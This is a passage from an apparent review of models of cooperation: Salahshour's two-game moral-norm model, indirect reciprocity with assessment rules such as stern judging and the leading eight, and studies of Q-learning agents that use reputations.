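This is because defectors can solve a Stag Hunt by themselves. If they all play down with one another, each earns the maximum of 5, and knowing who had cooperated would not help them. In a Snow Drift game, defectors keep failing to agree on who shovels, so agents gain from any visible difference between them.

When all eight strategies start out equally common and game B is the Snow Drift game, the population at first behaves as if the games were separate, and cooperators become rare. It then hardly matters to a defector whether it plays soft or hard with cooperators, so strategies that play soft with them can grow in number. With these payoffs, a rare cooperator that always plays hard does better than the defectors once about 53 per cent of defectors play soft with it. As cooperators then multiply rapidly, playing soft with them becomes clearly the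 best reply, since they play hard with defectors.

This explains the seemingly odd result that, in the anti-coordination games, the population is more likely to reach the cooperative state if it starts with few cooperators. Starting with many agents playing down also makes that state more likely.

The population could also adopt the reverse norm, under which agents play soft with defectors and hard with cooperators. But cooperators already give up payoff by cooperating, and this norm puts them at a further disadvantage. They disappear, so agents can no longer coordinate by distinguishing cooperators from defectors.

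### Coexistence and full cooperation

In the cooperative state with the Snow Drift game, only four strategies remain common: Cuu, Cdu, Ddu and Ddd. Defectors therefore play soft with cooperators, and cooperators play hard with defectors. Agents with the same record in the first game still cannot decide who should shovel, so they mix the two moves as before.

To see why cooperators and defectors coexist, suppose that cooperating always costs an agent *c* points and gives its opponent *b* points. In the Snow Drift game, a cooperator that meets a defector earns 5, whereas a defector in the same position averages 5/3, so the cooperator is ahead by 10/3. If the opponent is a cooperator, another cooperator averages 5/3 and a defector earns 1, so the lead is only 2/3. With a share *x* of cooperators in the population, their average lead is 10/3 − 8*x*/3. Cooperators increase as long as this is more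 than *c*, and the population settles at

$$x = \frac{10 - 3c}{8}$$

which is also what Salahshour's general formula gives for these payoffs. At a cost of 1, cooperators make up 87.5 per cent of the population, and at a cost of 3 only 12.5 per cent. They vanish when the cost reaches 10/3, even though the condition for a single pair allows costs of up to 4.

If the cost is below 2/3, defectors disappear. Salahshour calls this a puzzle, because the first game no longer distinguishes between agents once they all cooperate. His explanation is that the norm forms while cooperators are rare and then allows them to take over. Defectors stay out afterwards because most cooperators would still play hard against one. The share who would play soft has to stay below 1/3 − *c*/2, or about 13 per cent at a cost of 0.4. As with vengefulness in Axelrod's game, nothing maintains the readiness to play hard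 against defectors while nobody defects, but mutation keeps supplying new defectors. Full cooperation does not occur with the Battle of the Sexes or Leader at the payoffs in the table.

In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates scores 2 points less than one who defects if the other player cooperates, and 1 point less if the other player defects. Without mutation, the same calculation then gives about 64 per cent cooperators. The share of Snow Drift encounters in which nobody shovels falls from 44 to 24 per cent.

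With the Stag Hunt, a population in which everybody plays Cdu does not last, although it seems ideal because all agents cooperate and play down only with cooperators. Without defectors, Cdd agents earn as much as Cdu agents and can increase by chance. Defectors then invade, because Cdd agents play down with them too. The cooperative states that last are mixtures of Ddu with either Cdd or Cud.

### A threshold between two regimes

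Salahshour also varied game B continuously, keeping the payoffs for matching moves at 3 and 1 and changing the payoffs for differing moves. Cooperation did not evolve when these changes made game B a Prisoner's Dilemma. It also did not evolve in anti-coordination games whose payoffs lay below a certain boundary. Beyond the boundary, the population has two stable states, one with many cooperators and one with few, and which one it reaches depends on the starting mixture.

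He describes this as a symmetry-breaking phase transition, a term from physics. Below the boundary, agents treat cooperators and defectors alike in game B, and the cost of cooperating keeps cooperators rare. Above it, agents can come to treat the two differently. The names of the moves don't matter, because if playing down against up brings the higher payoff, down becomes the hard move and defectors play up with cooperators.

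Simulated populations of 1,000 agents reached the cooperative state at smaller payoffs for differing moves than the equations predict, because random fluctuations favoured cooperation.

### Neighbours and mistaken reputations

The contrast between the two types of game becomes sharper on the grid. Salahshour started one run with a mixture of Cdd and Ddu agents that would favour cooperation in the Stag Hunt if everyone mixed with everyone else. But on the grid, agents with the same strategy soon formed blocks. Cooperators can coordinate as well inside their blocks as defectors can inside theirs, but defectors earn more from the Prisoner's Dilemma where the blocks meet, so they gradually replaced the cooperators.

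When game B was an anti-coordination game, cooperation evolved on the grid regardless of the starting population. In the hardest test, Salahshour began with only Dud agents, who defect, play hard with cooperators and play soft with other defectors. The norm changed in several steps from there.

- Mutants of types Duu and Ddu spread first, because they play hard with defectors and the Dud agents give way to them.
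- Among the Ddu agents, who also give way to cooperators, Cuu and Cdu agents could then gain a foothold.
- Mixed areas of Cuu and Ddu expanded into areas of Duu and Dud. In these mixed areas, the Cuu agents help the Ddu agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the Ddu agents shovel for them in the Snow Drift game.

When mistakes about reputation are rare, a well-mixed population can settle in either the cooperative or the uncooperative state. At higher error rates, only the uncooperative state remains, and at an error rate of *η* = 0.5 a reputation contains no information. Cooperation returns above 0.5 because a reputation that is wrong 90 per cent of the time is as informative as one that is right 90 per cent of the time, and agents evolve to play soft with those who have a reputation for defecting.

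On the grid, strategies that favour cooperators became more common as the error rate rose towards 0.5, but cooperators became rarer because many agents mistook them for defectors. At 0.5, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was at its lowest, while the share of soft moves in game B was at its highest. In the Snow Drift game, that share was well above the equilibrium value of the simple game, although earlier research had found that a grid often reduces soft play in this game. Salahshour concludes that errors can promote cooperation in the Snow Drift game, but he does not attribute this to a moral norm, since no norm favouring cooperators exists at that error rate.

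### The Trojan horse

Salahshour concludes from these results that a moral system has two functions. It gets individuals to make sacrifices for others, and it brings order to situations in which everyone gains from knowing who should do what. "A moral system behaves like a Trojan horse", he told the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences (2022). In his view, self-interest is enough to establish the rule that creates order. Because that rule also rewards cooperators, it leads individuals to make sacrifices too.

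In Salahshour's model, the costly trait matters because its cost makes it rare at first, and while it is rare, agents lose little by treating its bearers well. This differs from costly signalling theory, the usual explanation of why generosity brings social advantages. In that theory, a generous act proves a hidden quality, such as wealth or skill, that a poorer or weaker individual could not fake, whereas Salahshour's agents have no hidden qualities.

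One weakness of the model is that the only visible difference between two agents is what they did in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff. Two real people in a snowdrift could toss a coin, or agree that whoever shovelled last time may stay in the car. The simulations show that a population can use behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma to assign roles, but they do not test whether it would still do so if agents could coordinate without giving up any payoff.

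### Norms that help nobody

The benefit *b* does not appear in the formula for the share of cooperators because it raises all payoffs equally. Every agent receives *b* whenever it meets a cooperator, whether or not it cooperates itself. Only the cost *c* falls on some agents and not others.

So *b* could be zero. "Cooperating" would then mean throwing away *c* points, and the agents would still come to defer to those who did it. The equilibrium is the same even if *b* is negative, so that cooperating also harms the other player. Salahshour suggests that this may help explain honour killings, severe and irrational punishment, and wasteful gift-giving. He adds that cultures of honour often arise where there is no effective law enforcement, which would fit the idea that their norms create order.

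He also writes that such norms are "just as effective" as beneficial ones in promoting order. This is correct for game B, where agents avoid the same number of clashes whatever the value of *b*. But if the costly act helps nobody (*b* = 0), every agent is worse off than it would be without the norm, although none can gain by abandoning it alone. In the mixed state, cooperators and defectors earn the same on average, so a defector's payoff represents everyone's. Each time it meets a cooperator, a defector receives *b* from the first game and 1 from the Snow Drift game. Without the norm, it would have averaged 5/3 in the Snow Drift game and received nothing in the first. The norm therefore leaves agents better off only if *b* is greater than 2/3. This holds in any real Prisoner's Dilemma with a mixed outcome, because *b* must exceed *c*, which is itself above 2/3.

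It is unclear how far this applies to actual customs. In the model, a population has only one costly act available, so a harmful norm never competes with a helpful one. Nor does any group lose members to a more prosperous neighbour. The model shows that harmful norms can persist among self-interested agents, but Salahshour's stronger claim, that they are "just as likely to evolve" as beneficial ones, holds only in this setting.

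### Whether this is a moral norm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* notes that social scientists have tended to blur the differences between moral norms, social norms and conventions. Salahshour's "moral norms" combine two patterns of behaviour that these distinctions separate.

All agents in the cooperative state follow the rule that defectors give way to cooperators, which resembles a convention about who goes first at a junction. Once the others follow it, an agent that breaks it only hurts itself. The other pattern, cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, does help others and lowers the cooperator's own payoff, but with the original payoffs more than a third of the agents never do it. Those who do also recover their loss. Salahshour himself describes the loss as something individuals give up for a high moral status, which brings them better treatment later.

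The cooperators are not especially kind either. Two thirds of them are of type Cuu, which refuses to shovel for anyone, including other cooperators.

Salahshour can reply that much of human morality does not require self-sacrifice. He lists fairness, loyalty, courage and deference to superiors as moral values that can benefit everyone who follows them. Capraro and Perc (2018), in *Grand challenges in social physics*, describe a study of 60 societies that found seven universal moral rules, among them "be brave" and "defer to authority". *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) also treats coordination as part of morality, because groups run into serious trouble if their members disagree about which behaviours are required or forbidden.

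This reply supports a broad use of the word "moral", but it doesn't remove the difficulty with *b*. If a moral norm requires agents to act for others or for fairness, the benefit to others should affect whether the norm exists, and here it doesn't. Agents defer to cooperators because cooperating is costly and therefore useful for telling agents apart. The norm counts as moral only because Salahshour chose a Prisoner's Dilemma as the first game. It would be more accurate to call it a costly convention that can support cooperation.

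Salahshour's model goes further than its predecessors in explaining where the reward for cooperation comes from. *Multi-games and a double game extension of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) also combines a Prisoner's Dilemma with a second game, but that game's payoffs, which represent a society's moral norm, reward cooperation from the start. In Salahshour's model, cooperators gain from the second game only if other agents have evolved to treat them well.

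### Static policies with reputations

Salahshour's agents have static policies, but in one variant of the model they also have reputations. The two features can therefore occur together, and the real difference between the two kinds of research that Tennant and colleagues describe is whether agents learn.

Reputation is unusually simple in this model. An agent inherits its move in the Prisoner's Dilemma and never changes it, so it can neither ruin nor repair its reputation. Observers also need no rule for deciding whether a defection was justified. Salahshour regards this as an advantage, because agents earn their reputation in one game and others act on it in another. In most models of reputation, both happen in the same game, so an agent that refuses to help a defector can look like a defector itself, and attempts to correct this lead to increasingly complicated rules of judgement.

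## Reputation with fixed strategies: from image scoring to stern judging

If agents judge one another by their latest actions, strangers may refuse to help an agent that recently refused to help someone else. Biologists call this mechanism indirect reciprocity, because the reward for helping comes from a third party and not from the agent that was helped. The agents discussed here still inherit or copy their strategies, but their reputations change during their lives.

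Researchers usually study indirect reciprocity with the donation game. One agent, the donor, can give up a payoff *c* so that another agent, the recipient, gains a larger payoff *b*. If the donor refuses, neither gets anything. When two agents choose at the same time whether to help each other, they play a Prisoner's Dilemma. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, each earns 4 if both help and 0 if neither does. If only one helps, that agent loses 1 and the other earns 5.

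### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, gave every agent a public score that started at 0, rose by 1 when the agent helped and fell by 1 when it refused. Each agent inherited a threshold and helped anyone whose score was at least that high. Scores ran from −5 to +5, so agents with a threshold of −5 helped everybody and those with a threshold of +6 helped nobody. In one run, 100 agents had an average of only 2.5 encounters each per generation, and the helper lost a tenth of what the recipient gained. After 166 generations every agent had a threshold of 0, the strictest at which agents still help newcomers.

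With mutation, cooperation came and went in endless cycles. While everybody helps, agents that help indiscriminately earn as much as agents that check scores. They can therefore become more common by chance, just as forgiving agents can in Axelrod's game. Defectors then exploit them and spread, until the agents that check scores drive the defectors out.

Cooperation also depended on how many agents knew the scores. When about ten randomly chosen agents saw each encounter, cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of a population of 20 over the long run, but only 47 per cent of a population of 50 and 18 per cent of a population of 100.

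Nowak and Sigmund explained this with a simpler model, in which an agent is good if it helped the last time it was a donor and bad if it refused. "Discriminators" refuse agents they know to be bad and help everyone else. Each knows another agent's reputation with probability *q*. Suppose that everybody is a discriminator and that the game goes on for a long time. A donor that helps pays *c* and has a good reputation until it is next a donor. Since it is equally likely to be donor or recipient in any round, it can expect to be a recipient once in between. With a bad reputation it would then lose *b* with probability *q*. Helping is therefore worthwhile if *qb* > *c*, or

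$$q > \frac{c}{b}$$

With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, agents need to know more than a fifth of the others' reputations. In a shorter game, the average number of rounds must also exceed (*bq* + *c*)/(*bq* − *c*), which is about 2.3 if agents know half of the reputations (*q* = 0.5).

This calculation also omits the recipient's reputation, which is the flaw in image scoring. A donor that helps a bad agent loses the same *c* and protects its own reputation just as well as one that helps a good agent. Nowak and Sigmund acknowledged that a discriminator who refuses to help a low scorer lowers its own score. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) point out in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* that an agent has no reason to help some partners and not others unless it is completely indifferent between helping and refusing.

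Mistakes make this worse. If discriminators know all reputations, a donor becomes good by helping a good agent and bad by refusing a bad one. The donor in effect takes on its recipient's reputation, so a bad reputation that began as a mistake can spread. If errors turn good reputations bad as often as they turn bad ones good, half the agents eventually have a bad reputation. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later models by Leimar and Hammerstein and by Panchanathan and Boyd confirmed that image scoring does not stabilise cooperation when agents make errors.

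### Assessment rules and action rules

Observers can avoid this problem if they consider whom the donor refused. An assessment rule turns an observed action into a new reputation for the donor. A first-order rule, such as image scoring, uses only the action. A second-order rule also uses the recipient's reputation, and a third-order rule adds the donor's own previous reputation. With two reputations and two actions, there are 4 first-order rules, 16 second-order rules and 256 third-order rules, if each count includes the simpler rules.

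Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, number the 16 second-order rules from 0 to 15. Each rule assigns the donor a reputation in four situations, which have the values 8, 4, 2 and 1. The rule's number is the sum of the values of the situations in which it gives the donor a good reputation.

| Assessment rule | Refuses a bad agent (8) | Refuses a good agent (4) | Helps a bad agent (2) | Helps a good agent (1) |
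|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| 3, image scoring | bad | bad | good | good |
| 9, stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| 11, simple standing | good | bad | good | good |

Stern judging (rule 9, or 1001 in binary) and simple standing (rule 11, or 1011) both let an agent refuse to help another with a bad reputation and keep its own good reputation. Helping such an agent gives the helper a bad reputation under stern judging but a good one under simple standing.

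An action rule determines whether an agent cooperates, given its own reputation and its partner's. This again gives four situations and 16 rules. Each rule's number is the sum of the values assigned to the situations in which the agent cooperates.

| Action rule | Self bad, partner bad (8) | Self bad, partner good (4) | Self good, partner bad (2) | Self good, partner good (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
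| 0 | defects | defects | defects | defects |
| 5 | defects | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| 10 | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |
| 15 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |

Action rule 5 is the discriminator's rule. Action rule 10 reverses it, so an agent that uses it cooperates only with "bad" partners. This can still lead to cooperation, because "good" and "bad" are only names for the labels 1 and 0. If everybody uses action rule 10 under assessment rule 9, an agent becomes "bad" by cooperating with a "bad" partner or defecting against a "good" one. Soon everyone is "bad" and everyone cooperates. Agents therefore have to agree on what the labels mean before reputations can help them.

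### What a defection costs under stern judging

Suppose all agents use action rule 5 under assessment rule 9, with *b* = 5 and *c* = 1. In each round they meet in random pairs, and both members of a pair act as donors. If all begin with good reputations, they all cooperate, earn 4 points a round and keep those reputations.

If one agent defects on a good partner, it earns 5 instead of 4 and becomes bad. In the next round, its new partner refuses to help it. The offender still follows action rule 5, so it helps this partner, who is good. It earns −1 instead of 4 but recovers its good reputation. Defecting once gains the agent 1 point and then loses it 5, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is below one fifth, which is again *c*/*b*. An agent that keeps defecting earns 0 in every later round instead of 4.

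The partner that refuses to help the offender loses nothing. It earns 5 and stays good, whereas helping would have earned it 4 and made it bad. By contrast, punishers in Axelrod's game lose points whenever they punish, and discriminators under image scoring damage their own reputation when they refuse to help. Stern judging also makes it harder for indiscriminate helpers to spread, because they become bad whenever they help an agent with a bad reputation.

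But universal defection is still an equilibrium. If nobody ever cooperates, agents become good by meeting a bad partner and bad by meeting a good one, so at any time about half of them are good. These reputations don't affect what anyone does. A single agent that switches to action rule 5 would keep a good reputation but gain nothing from it, and would lose 1 point in about half of its encounters.

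The switch becomes profitable if enough others make it too. Let a share *x* of the agents use action rule 5 while the rest always defect. Without errors, the discriminators are always good, and a defector is good with probability (1 − *x*)/(2 − *x*). A discriminator's average payoff then exceeds a defector's by

$$\frac{5x - 1}{2 - x}$$

points a round. Discriminators do better once they make up more than a fifth of the population, and worse below that. Anastassacos and colleagues therefore compare a Prisoner's Dilemma with reputations to a Stag Hunt, and they found that Q-learning agents under rule 9 mostly end up defecting.

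### The leading eight

Stern judging is one of many rules that might work. *The leading eight* (Ohtsuki and Iwasa, 2006) reports on a search through all 4,096 combinations of the 256 third-order assessment rules and 16 action rules.

In *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*, Murase and Hilbe (2023) describe two conditions that a successful combination meets. First, if everybody follows it, the cooperation rate approaches 100 per cent as errors become rare. Second, when errors are rare but do occur, any tiny minority that behaves differently earns strictly less than the rest. The second condition needs testing only against minorities with different action rules, because reputations are public and a tiny minority has no influence on them.

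Eight combinations meet both conditions whenever *b* is greater than *c*, and they agree on most points.

| Donor | Recipient | What the donor does | Reputation if it helps | Reputation if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | helps | good | bad |
| bad | good | helps | good | bad |
| good | bad | refuses | varies | good |
| bad | bad | varies | varies | varies |

The first row keeps cooperation going and identifies defectors. The second lets an agent with a bad reputation regain a good one by helping, which Murase and Hilbe call apology and forgiveness. The third makes it legitimate to refuse to help a bad agent, which image scoring does not. The three reputations that vary can each be good or bad, giving 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 assessment rules. When both agents are bad, the donor helps only if helping would make it good and refusing would not. Of the eight rules, only stern judging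 and simple standing do not depend on the donor's own reputation.

Murase and Hilbe also identify a "secondary sixteen" that can be stable, but *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations* (2021) describes the leading eight as the only ones that sustain cooperation over a broad range of benefit-to-cost ratios. Ohtsuki and Iwasa noted in a later paper that their search was limited to populations in which everyone uses the same strategy. A rule that is stable once everyone follows it may still be unable to establish itself in a mixed population.

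### How complicated a rule needs to be

In *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation*, Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018) tested assessment rules in mixed populations and included fourth-order rules, which also use the recipient's previous reputation. This extra information raises the number of possible assessment rules to 65,536 and action rules to 256.

Santos and colleagues simulated all 65,536 assessment rules, running each one 15 times for 15,000 generations, and recorded how often donors helped. In each simulation, the assessment rule was fixed and public, and 50 agents started with random action rules. Agents then copied more successful agents according to the Fermi rule and occasionally mutated. Helping gave the recipient a benefit of 5 at a cost of 1 to the donor, and each kind of error had a probability of 1 per cent.

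One way to measure a rule's complexity is to write the conditions for a good reputation as briefly as possible and count the terms. Image scoring needs one term ("the donor helps"). Simple standing needs two ("the donor helps, or the recipient is bad"). Stern judging needs four ("the donor helps and the recipient is good, or the donor refuses and the recipient is bad"). The most complex rules need 32.

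Under stern judging, donors helped in more than 90 per cent of encounters, and no rule with more terms did better. Only about 0.2 per cent of all the rules passed 90 per cent. Simple standing works well when agents can choose only among simpler action rules, but it did not work well here.

Santos and colleagues found a pattern among the successful rules in how they judge an agent's treatment of a recipient whose reputation has stayed the same for two turns. An agent becomes good by helping a recipient that has stayed good, and bad by refusing to help one. A good agent stays good if it refuses to help a recipient that has stayed bad, but becomes bad if it helps one. Simple standing departs from this pattern because it lets a good agent stay good after helping a recipient that has stayed bad. Stern judging is the simplest rule that fits the whole pattern.

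The action rules that agents adopted under stern judging were also simple, which matters if complicated rules take effort to follow. When Santos and colleagues penalized agents for the complexity of their action rules, stern judging still produced high cooperation, while cooperation fell most under the more elaborate fourth-order rules.

In these studies, the designers chose one assessment rule for everyone, and only the action rules evolved. The results therefore show which shared assessment rules support cooperation, but not how a population would come to share one. In some later studies, agents learn the assessment rule as well.

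### When agents disagree about who is good

The most serious objection to these models is that they assume reputations are public. In Ohtsuki and Iwasa's model, everybody always agrees on who is good. Santos and colleagues let agents occasionally misremember a reputation, but each agent still has a single official reputation.

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, gave each agent its own list of who is good and who is bad. Agents other than the donor and the recipient had a 90 per cent chance of seeing an encounter, and anyone who learned of the donor's action had a 5 per cent chance of mistaking help for refusal or the reverse. An agent might then refuse to help a partner that it alone regards as bad. The others see it refuse a partner they regard as good, and they think less of it.

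Stern judging is especially vulnerable. Suppose two observers disagree about a recipient. If the donor helps, the observer who thinks the recipient is good approves and the other disapproves. If the donor refuses, their verdicts reverse. Either way, they now disagree about the donor as well, unless one of them misperceives the action. Disagreements therefore spread from one agent to the next, and errors keep adding new ones. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, agents using stern judging eventually held random opinions of everyone.

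Hilbe and colleagues then let each of the leading eight compete in a population of 50 with agents that always cooperate and agents that always defect, at *b* = 5 and *c* = 1. The table shows how the eight rules fill in the three reputations on which they differ, and how common each strategy was over the long run. (The remaining agents were almost all defectors.)

| Assessment rule | Good agent helps a bad one | Bad agent helps a bad one | Bad agent refuses a bad one | Share of the population |
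|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | good | good | bad | 30.0% |
| L2, consistent standing | bad | good | bad | 89.1% |
| L3, simple standing | good | good | good | 0.5% |
| L4 | good | bad | good | 0.1% |
| L5 | bad | good | good | 0.5% |
| L6, stern judging | bad | bad | good | 0.0% |
| L7, staying | good | bad | bad | 24.4% |
| L8, judging | bad | bad | bad | 50.0% |

The four rules with shares below 1 per cent all give a bad agent a good reputation for refusing to help another bad agent. Defectors can therefore gain good reputations by meeting one another, which happens more easily when there are more of them. In an earlier test with equal numbers of discriminators, cooperators and defectors, agents using these four rules regarded between 31 and 50 per cent of the defectors as good. The 50 per cent share for judging is misleading, because agents using it come to see everyone as bad and never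 help.

Only consistent standing clearly beat the defectors. Under this rule, a bad agent that meets another bad agent can recover its own reputation only by helping. But even consistent standing rarely brought cooperation above 65 per cent. A population that uses it recovers from any single disagreement, but so slowly that new errors often occur in the meantime. Strategies that differ from consistent standing in a single entry may also be able to invade.

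The results for simple standing depend on the setting. In *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks*, Sasaki, Yamamoto and colleagues (2017) placed 400 agents on a ring where each could help only its nearest neighbours. Each judgement had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. When a single observer judged each encounter and everyone adopted its verdict, mistakes included, both stern judging and simple standing could produce full cooperation. When all agents watched every encounter and judged it for themselves, cooperation under stern judging fell to zero except when the benefits of help were high and agents had few neighbours, while simple standing still produced full cooperation under a wide range of conditions.

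This seems to contradict Hilbe and colleagues, who found that simple standing almost died out. But the agents on the ring made fewer errors and copied only their neighbours. They also started each generation with a clean record and played only 50 rounds as donors, which left less time for disagreements to build up. In both studies, stern judging, the best rule when reputations are public, does badly when they are private.

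### Gossip, generosity and simpler records

One reply is that people do not form their opinions in isolation. Hilbe and colleagues mention experiments in which gossip changed participants' beliefs and aligned their behaviour, even when they had all seen the same events. They suggest that rules that fail under private judgement may sustain full cooperation if agents share and discuss what they know, but they did not simulate this. The suggestion is plausible because perfect gossip would restore the public reputations that the earlier models assumed, though gossip can also spread errors.

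Agents could also be generous, sometimes helping a partner they regard as bad or forgiving an action that their rule condemns. Murase and Hilbe report that one such rule, Generous Scoring, is cooperative and forms an equilibrium, but not a strict one, so agents could deviate without losing anything. Adding generosity to the leading eight does not restore cooperation when information is noisy. Replacing the labels "good" and "bad" with a finer scale has worked better, because one mistaken observation then need not change an agent's reputation from good to bad.

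To know whether a refusal was justified, an observer needs the recipient's reputation, which depends on how the recipient treated its own earlier partners, and so on. Clark and colleagues avoid this problem with a simpler record that only counts how often an agent has defected. An agent is good while its count is below a fixed limit, and two agents cooperate only if both are good.

This returns to first-order information, so it might seem to bring back the flaw in image scoring. A defection adds 1 to an agent's record whether the partner was good or bad. For an agent to defect on bad partners but not on good ones, it must therefore have more to gain by defecting when its partner also defects. Clark and colleagues divide the payoffs by the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. On this scale, *g* is what an agent gains by defecting on a cooperator, and *l* is what it loses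 by cooperating with a defector. Their strategies can form a strict equilibrium if

$$g < \frac{l}{1 + l}$$

With *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 2.5, for example, up to about 71 per cent of agents can be cooperators if lives are long and errors rare. But in the donation game *g* and *l* are always equal, because helping costs *c* whatever the partner does. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, both are 0.25, and the condition would require *g* to be below 0.2. The Prisoner's Dilemma that Tennant and colleagues used doesn't meet the condition either, since *g* and *l* are both 1. When the gain from defecting is the same whatever the partner does, a record of an agent's own actions is not enough for a strict cooperative equilibrium, because observers also need to know whom the agent refused.

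## Q-learning agents given reputations: the 2021 study by Anastassacos and colleagues

In the models of reputation described so far, an agent inherits or copies a complete action rule. In 2021, Anastassacos and colleagues tested whether agents can instead learn such a rule from the rewards they earn. Hailes and Musolesi, two of the four researchers, later wrote the 2023 study with Tennant.

Learning agents with reputations have to coordinate on what the labels 1 and 0 mean and on how to assign them. Anastassacos and colleagues began with the meaning alone. A central observer labelled every agent by stern judging (assessment rule 9), so the agents only had to learn how to treat partners with each label.

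### Ten learners and an imposed rule

The population consisted of ten Q-learning agents. In each encounter, two agents chosen at random played a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player who helped lost 1 point and gave the other player *b* points. After each episode of 200 encounters, the agents updated their Q-values from their stored experiences, then discarded these experiences because the other agents would behave differently in the next episode. The learning rate was 0.01 and the discount factor 0.99. Agents acted at random a tenth of the time throughout, and the observer assigned the wrong label about once in a thousand judgements. Anastassacos and colleagues ran each setting 20 times for 10,000 episodes and measured cooperation over the second half of each run.

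Even when the benefit of help was ten times its cost, cooperation reached only about 40 per cent. When the benefit was five times the cost, stern judging did hardly better than rule 0, under which everyone always has a bad reputation, so reputations contain no information. For ten agents at this ratio, Anastassacos and colleagues cite evolutionary predictions of 70 to 75 per cent cooperation, based on a model in *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies* (Santos, Santos and Pacheco, 2016).

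The comparison with rule 0 is important because learners sometimes cooperate for reasons that have nothing to do with reputation. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analysed two Q-learners in a one-shot game without reputations. If the learners start with optimistic estimates, they can settle into cooperating most of the time, as long as their exploration rate is below

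$$1 - \sqrt{c/b}$$

At a ratio of 5, this limit is about 55 per cent, far above the 10 per cent that Anastassacos and colleagues used. Defecting would still earn these two learners more, but they explore too little to discover this. A moderate level of cooperation is therefore weak evidence that reputations work. Comparing stern judging with rule 0 is a better test, and at a ratio of 5 stern judging did only slightly better.

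### Why the learners ended up defecting

Universal defection remains an equilibrium under stern judging, as it is in a Stag Hunt, so the outcome depends on what the learners experience early on. While agents act more or less at random, a good reputation brings no more help than a bad one. An agent that helps then loses a point and gains nothing, so agents learn to defect. Once most defect, few agents are left to reward a good reputation.

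Anastassacos and colleagues also point to non-stationarity, since a Q-learning agent cannot take into account that the others might start to use reputations later.

### Whether agents see their own reputation

A learner also has to connect the help it gives with help it later receives from a different agent. Whether Q-learning can make this connection depends on whether an agent sees its own reputation, and the 2021 paper is inconsistent about this. Its description of the algorithm lists only the opponent's reputation as the state, but the action rules the agents are supposed to learn have four entries, one for each combination of the two agents' reputations.

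Suppose that every other agent already uses action rule 5 (help good partners, refuse bad ones) and that *b* is 5. Formulas from Geng and colleagues then give the following Q-values for an agent that sees both reputations and has a good partner.

| Agent's own reputation | Helps | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 400 | 396.05 |
| Bad | 395 | 391.05 |

An agent with a good reputation gains an extra point if it refuses to help. But in the next encounter it is in the second row, where its prospects are 5 points worse. After discounting, this loss is 4.95 points, so helping is better by 3.95 points. An agent can learn this through Q-learning because each update adds the value of the next state to the reward.

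If the agent sees only its partner's label, the two rows become one. The next state is then the label of the next random partner, which doesn't depend on what the agent has just done. The agent still loses 5 points later for refusing, but this loss lowers its estimates for helping and refusing equally. The estimate for refusing therefore stays 1 point higher, however the other agents behave. Such agents could not learn that a good reputation earns more points, even in a population that rewarded it perfectly.

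The agents in the 2021 study probably saw their own reputations. If they hadn't, refusing would always have looked better to them, and it would be hard to explain why, in later experiments, they learned action rule 5 when a few other agents already used it.

Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, treat this connection as a central difficulty. They call it the influence attribution problem, because an action affects the agent's later rewards only through the opinions and decisions of many others. They placed one learner at a time in a population with fixed rules, such as stern judging or simple standing. Learners using four standard or reputation-based methods ended up treating everybody alike whenever success required distinguishing between partners. The other agents' rules never changed, so changes in those rules could not have caused the failure. A learner that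 explicitly calculated how its actions would affect its reputation, and thus its later treatment, earned 99 per cent of what full cooperation would bring.

In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) programmed each of 50 Q-learners to treat receiving or being refused help as the result of its own latest action as a donor. The agents did not see their own reputations. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 10, cooperation under stern judging came close to the level that evolutionary analysis predicted. Linking help to the agent's own action therefore made learning easier, but at lower ratios cooperation still depended heavily on how many agents started with Q-values that favoured helping good partners.

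### Why copying works better

The problem of credit does not arise in evolutionary models. In the 2016 model, agents choose among only four action rules: help everyone, help no one, help the good, or help the bad. None of these rules depends on the agent's own reputation. Agents copy rules that bring high average payoffs, which Santos and colleagues calculate after reputations have settled. A discriminator's payoff therefore includes the help that its good reputation has brought. An imitator can adopt the rule without knowing why it works, whereas a Q-learner has to build it one entry at a time from rewards that arrive later.

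Chance also helps small populations of imitators. With *b* = 5, discriminators do better than defectors once they make up more than about a fifth of the population. Among ten agents, two or three discriminators are enough, and a few chance imitations can produce them.

Geng and colleagues analysed Q-learning in a one-shot Stag Hunt and found that random variation in the agents' experiences can also push a population from defection to cooperation. This happens more often if agents learn from small batches of experience, because a few unusual encounters then have more influence on each update. A higher learning rate has the same effect. In the formula for how often the population makes this switch, dividing the learning rate by ten is equivalent to making the batches ten times larger. Geng and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 in their main simulations, compared with 0.01 in the 2021 study.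 They also report that learners that began by always defecting could reach cooperation under each of the leading eight rules.

Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replied to what he calls the "pessimistic" earlier findings. He let 500 Q-learners see both their own and their partner's reputation. They learned to cooperate under stern judging and simple standing, but defected under image scoring and two other rules. At first, discriminators and defectors competed, but once there were enough discriminators, the rest of the population quickly followed. This took fewer discriminators under stern judging than under simple standing. How agents updated their estimates also mattered, and noisier updates helped, in line with the analysis by Geng and colleagues.

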